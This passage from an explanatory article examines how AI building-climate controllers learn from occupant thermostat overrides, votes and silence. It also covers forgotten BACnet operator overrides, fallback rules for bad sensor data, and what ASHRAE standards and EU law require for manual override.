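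Response times also leave out people who are uncomfortable but never touch the thermostat. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* used data from about 27,000 thermostats and found that half of the people who corrected a setpoint did so within about 30 minutes. If only half of uncomfortable people ever correct the setpoint, only a quarter of all uncomfortable people will have done so after 30 minutes.

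An override doesn't prove that the automation was wrong. In the same data, fewer than half of the manual corrections followed a scheduled change. Many people were correcting a setting that they or someone else in the house had chosen manually.

### Learning from silence in Ottawa

A control system tested in an academic building in Ottawa had a learning rule that assumed silent occupants were comfortable. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* summarises the study, which was co-authored by the company's founder and published in *Energy & Buildings*. The system used a multi-armed bandit, a method for repeatedly choosing among options whose results are uncertain at first.

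The system changed a zone's temperature slightly and waited. It recorded a success if the change lowered energy use and nobody touched the thermostat, and a failure if somebody changed the temperature. Over many trials, it moved towards the most efficient setpoint that people seemed to accept.

In one zone, the system saved up to 12.7% of energy by keeping the temperature slightly lower in winter. In another, where people preferred warmer conditions, it kept the temperature higher. The 12.7% figure is the best result, not the average, and the company's account does not give the number of occupants or thermostat changes, or the length of the trial.

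BrainBox AI explains that people who are comfortable leave the thermostat alone. But the thermostat also goes untouched when the room is empty, or when people don't know that it works or have given up on it. The account doesn't mention any step to rule these out. The cooler zone may have contained people who liked cooler air or who rarely touched the thermostat.

The absence of a thermostat change can be weak evidence that occupants are comfortable. Suppose a new temperature has a 50% chance of being uncomfortable, the occupant is in the room for 60% of the trials, and 35% of people would change the thermostat if they were uncomfortable. An uncomfortable temperature would then lead to a thermostat change in 0.6 × 0.35, or 21%, of trials. If each trial involved a different person, ten trials without a change would reduce the chance that the temperature was uncomfortable from 50% to about 9%.

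But the same person usually uses the same office. If that person is among the 65% who never touch the thermostat, more trials add no information. However long the silence lasts, the chance that the temperature is uncomfortable can fall only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5} \approx 39\%.$$

Alan, Shann and colleagues gave 30 British households smart thermostats that automated the heating based on each household's preferences and changing electricity prices. After a month, the households had come to understand the system differently and used it in different ways. Two people who leave the thermostat alone may therefore have different reasons for doing so.

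A safer rule would record a win only if a sensor detects somebody and that person has used the thermostat before. If the sensor missed someone sitting still, the system would ignore that trial, so the error would do little harm. The system could also occasionally ask people about their comfort, to reach those who never touch the thermostat.

Liang and colleagues found in simulation that feedback could keep the number of overrides reasonable even without occupancy data. Their simulated occupants never stopped using the thermostat, and learning from overrides works best when people behave this way.

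### Votes in a Singapore building

*Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning* (Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in an 850-square-metre space with 11 zones in a commercial building in Singapore. People scanned a code in their zone and voted "Too cold", "OK" or "Too hot". The controller used a neural network to predict indoor conditions and aimed for a target Predicted Mean Vote (PMV).

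The software counted the votes every 18 minutes and changed the target only if at least 20% of the zone's estimated occupants had voted and one complaint had more than twice as many votes as its opposite. Each change was 0.2 points of PMV, roughly two-thirds of a degree Celsius for someone in summer clothes, and the target always stayed between −0.5 and +0.5. If nobody had voted in the past hour, the target did not move. The system thus avoided the main weakness of the Ottawa rule, treating a lack of feedback as a reason to save more energy.

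The 20% threshold prevents one person from changing the temperature for a whole zone, but it can also block a justified complaint. In a zone of 20 people, four have to vote within the same 18 minutes. If everyone is too hot and each has a one-in-ten chance of voting in that time, the chance of reaching four votes is about 13%. The number of votes required also depends on the system's occupancy estimate. If it counts 40 people instead of 20, it requires eight votes, which the 20 people would almost never reach at that rate.

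The controller moved the temperature in the requested direction in 82.4% of cases. This is useful because occupants are more likely to vote again if their last vote had an effect. The figure does not show whether the change was large or quick enough to satisfy the people who asked for it.

The energy result is less convincing. Days with at least one complaint used about 12% less energy than similar days without any. Most complaints were "Too hot", and extra cooling should increase energy use. Sreenivasan and colleagues note that carbon dioxide was slightly lower on the days with complaints, so fewer people may have been present.

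The study also counted a day as occupied if carbon dioxide averaged more than 420 parts per million. That is close to the outdoor level, so it would exclude few days. Turning the voting system on and off in alternate weeks would be a fairer test.

They also interpret the votes as support for PMV because the target averaged close to zero, but the software never let the target move more than half a point from zero.

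In 2025, Sacramento's utility tried learning from customers without asking them to vote. It looked at each home's hourly electricity savings during earlier events. If a home had saved energy for two hours but not in the third, the utility made its next event two hours long. This shortens events for people who override late, but also for homes where the air conditioner came back on by itself.

### Overrides that nobody releases

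An operator's override often has no set end time. Many building systems communicate using BACnet, an ASHRAE standard. Each valve, fan or setpoint that the system can command has 16 priority slots, and the device follows the highest-priority slot that contains a command. Operators' manual commands normally go into slot 8 and automatic programs use lower-priority slots, so a manual command overrides the programs until a person or a timer clears it.

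Suppose an operator turns on a fan for a Friday evening event and forgets about it. If the fan normally runs 60 hours a week, it now runs 168, or 2.8 times as long. The AI controller may keep sending commands to switch it off, but they have no effect.

Fetsch, in *Budget-Friendly Decarbonization*, warns that unnecessary overrides in hospitals waste energy, wear out equipment and, in the worst case, can contribute to failures in critical spaces. Fetsch works for Trane, which sells building controls, and gives no figure for how common forgotten overrides are. Measured rates seem scarce, although an owner could easily measure the rate in their own building by listing every point with a command in slot 8 and checking how long each command has been there.

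Forgotten overrides can build up even in a building where staff rarely make them. The average number in force is the number made each week times the average number of weeks each one lasts. If operators make two a week, an average of 52 will be in force if each lasts half a year, compared with two if each expires after a week.

An override can also hide a fault. If a temperature sensor reads 3°C too high, the controller keeps the room too cold. Once an operator opens the heating valve fully, the complaints stop and nobody has a reason to check the faulty sensor. Like the lost messages described earlier, the override can also mislead a learning controller that records only the valve position it requested.

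Expiry times solve the first problem but can bring back the second. When the operator's command expires, the system goes back to using the faulty sensor and the room gets cold. Someone working late has a similar difficulty if an override expires while a motion sensor still reports an empty room. The system should warn people before an override ends and let them extend it. If someone makes the same override several times, it should also send a repair request, because repeated corrections are good evidence of a fault.

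The right expiry time for a manual override depends on the room and the reason for the override. Two hours may be enough for a person working late, while a technician waiting for a part may need a week. In a hospital isolation room, automatic expiry could cancel airflow that staff had set on purpose, so an alarm that prompts staff to review the override is safer.

Fetsch recommends recording the reason for each override and how long it lasts. A useful log would also include who made the override, the value before and after, and what staff later found. An owner could use the staff findings to calculate how often people were right to override the AI. Without those findings, a drop in overrides could mean a better controller, more tolerant occupants or operators who had stopped checking.

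### A fallback sequence for missing or strange data

Local control does not always take over when an AI program fails. If the program puts a room into setback and then loses its connection, its last command can remain in its BACnet slot. The local controller then keeps the room at the setback temperature until something clears the command.

Zech and colleagues recommend starting with the fewest sensors that a control task needs and deciding in advance what to do if any of them is missing or out of date. When data quality falls too low, the system should switch to cautious fixed rules. The following sequence applies that advice, with illustrative numbers:

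1. Check the age of each reading. If a sensor normally reports every five minutes, treat a reading more than 15 minutes old as missing.
2. Check whether the reading is plausible. The invented office from the simulations section cools by about 2°C an hour without heating, so a drop of 5°C in five minutes points to a sensor fault. A reading that never changes is also suspicious.
3. Replace missing information with the assumption that protects people. Treat a room as occupied if its occupancy sensor fails, and supply full outdoor air if its carbon dioxide sensor fails.
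4. Put a timer on the AI's commands. If the program doesn't renew a command within 30 minutes, clear it and return to a schedule stored in the building, so that a dropped internet connection cannot hold a room in setback.
5. Compare the AI's predictions with what happens. If the model expected 21°C and the room has been at 19°C for three hours, conditions may be unlike those it learned from. Restrict it to small changes or switch it off in that zone.
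6. Tell the operator what failed, when it failed and which rule is now in control.
7. Return to AI control only after the data have been sound for several hours. Reset the local controllers' accumulated errors first, so that the room does not overshoot.

Fallback should cover as small an area as possible. Suppose a building has 100 sensors and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If one alarm switches the whole building to fixed rules, false alarms will trigger the switch on about 10% of days. The owner would lose much of the AI's benefit, and staff might turn the checks off. Switching only the affected zone would preserve most of that benefit.

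The sequence would not catch the most common false vacancy, which occurs when a working motion sensor misses someone reading at a desk. The sensor's signal that the room is empty is recent, plausible and consistent, so only a better sensor, a longer time-out, a fixed limit or the person in the room can correct the error.

Evidence from real buildings covers only parts of such a fallback sequence. Zech and colleagues leave field validation of their advice to later work. The minimum setpoint in the Indiana house was a limit rather than a full fallback. A direct test would disconnect the AI on ordinary working days, feed it frozen and false readings, and measure how long the building took to respond and how far conditions drifted.

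Fallback can also go wrong if nobody can override it, as with the school lights at Minnechaug.

### What standards and laws require

ASHRAE's energy standard for commercial buildings provides for people who work late. It gives designers several ways to shut down heating and cooling automatically outside working hours. If they use a time clock, it must include an accessible manual override that can run the system for up to two hours. The override temporarily restores normal operation but does not let anyone change the temperature setting, for example from 21°C to 23°C.

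ASHRAE's ventilation standard has a fallback rule of its own, the return to full airflow described earlier for failed carbon dioxide sensors.

The EU's 2024 buildings directive requires automation in large non-residential buildings where it is technically and economically feasible. The requirement first applied to buildings with heating or air-conditioning systems above 290 kW and will extend to those with systems above 70 kW from the end of 2029. The automation must monitor and record energy use, allow it to be adjusted, and detect losses of efficiency. These records could help staff find forgotten overrides, but the functions the directive requires do not include an override for occupants.

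The EU AI Act is harder to apply. Zech and colleagues describe building AI as low-risk under the Act, but also mention duties of transparency, logging and human oversight for certain building systems. Both can be true, because the Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in supplying heating, water, gas or electricity. A program that chooses setpoints for an office is probably not high-risk. One that protects a district heating network from dangerous pressure could be, but one that only reduces the network's energy use probably isn't.

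The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can disregard, override or stop the AI. The EU has been phasing in these duties. Owners whose systems aren't covered can still choose to meet the same standard. Korus-Du and colleagues argue that home energy automation should stay visible and correctable, because residents can find it hard to undo a wrong guess about what they want.
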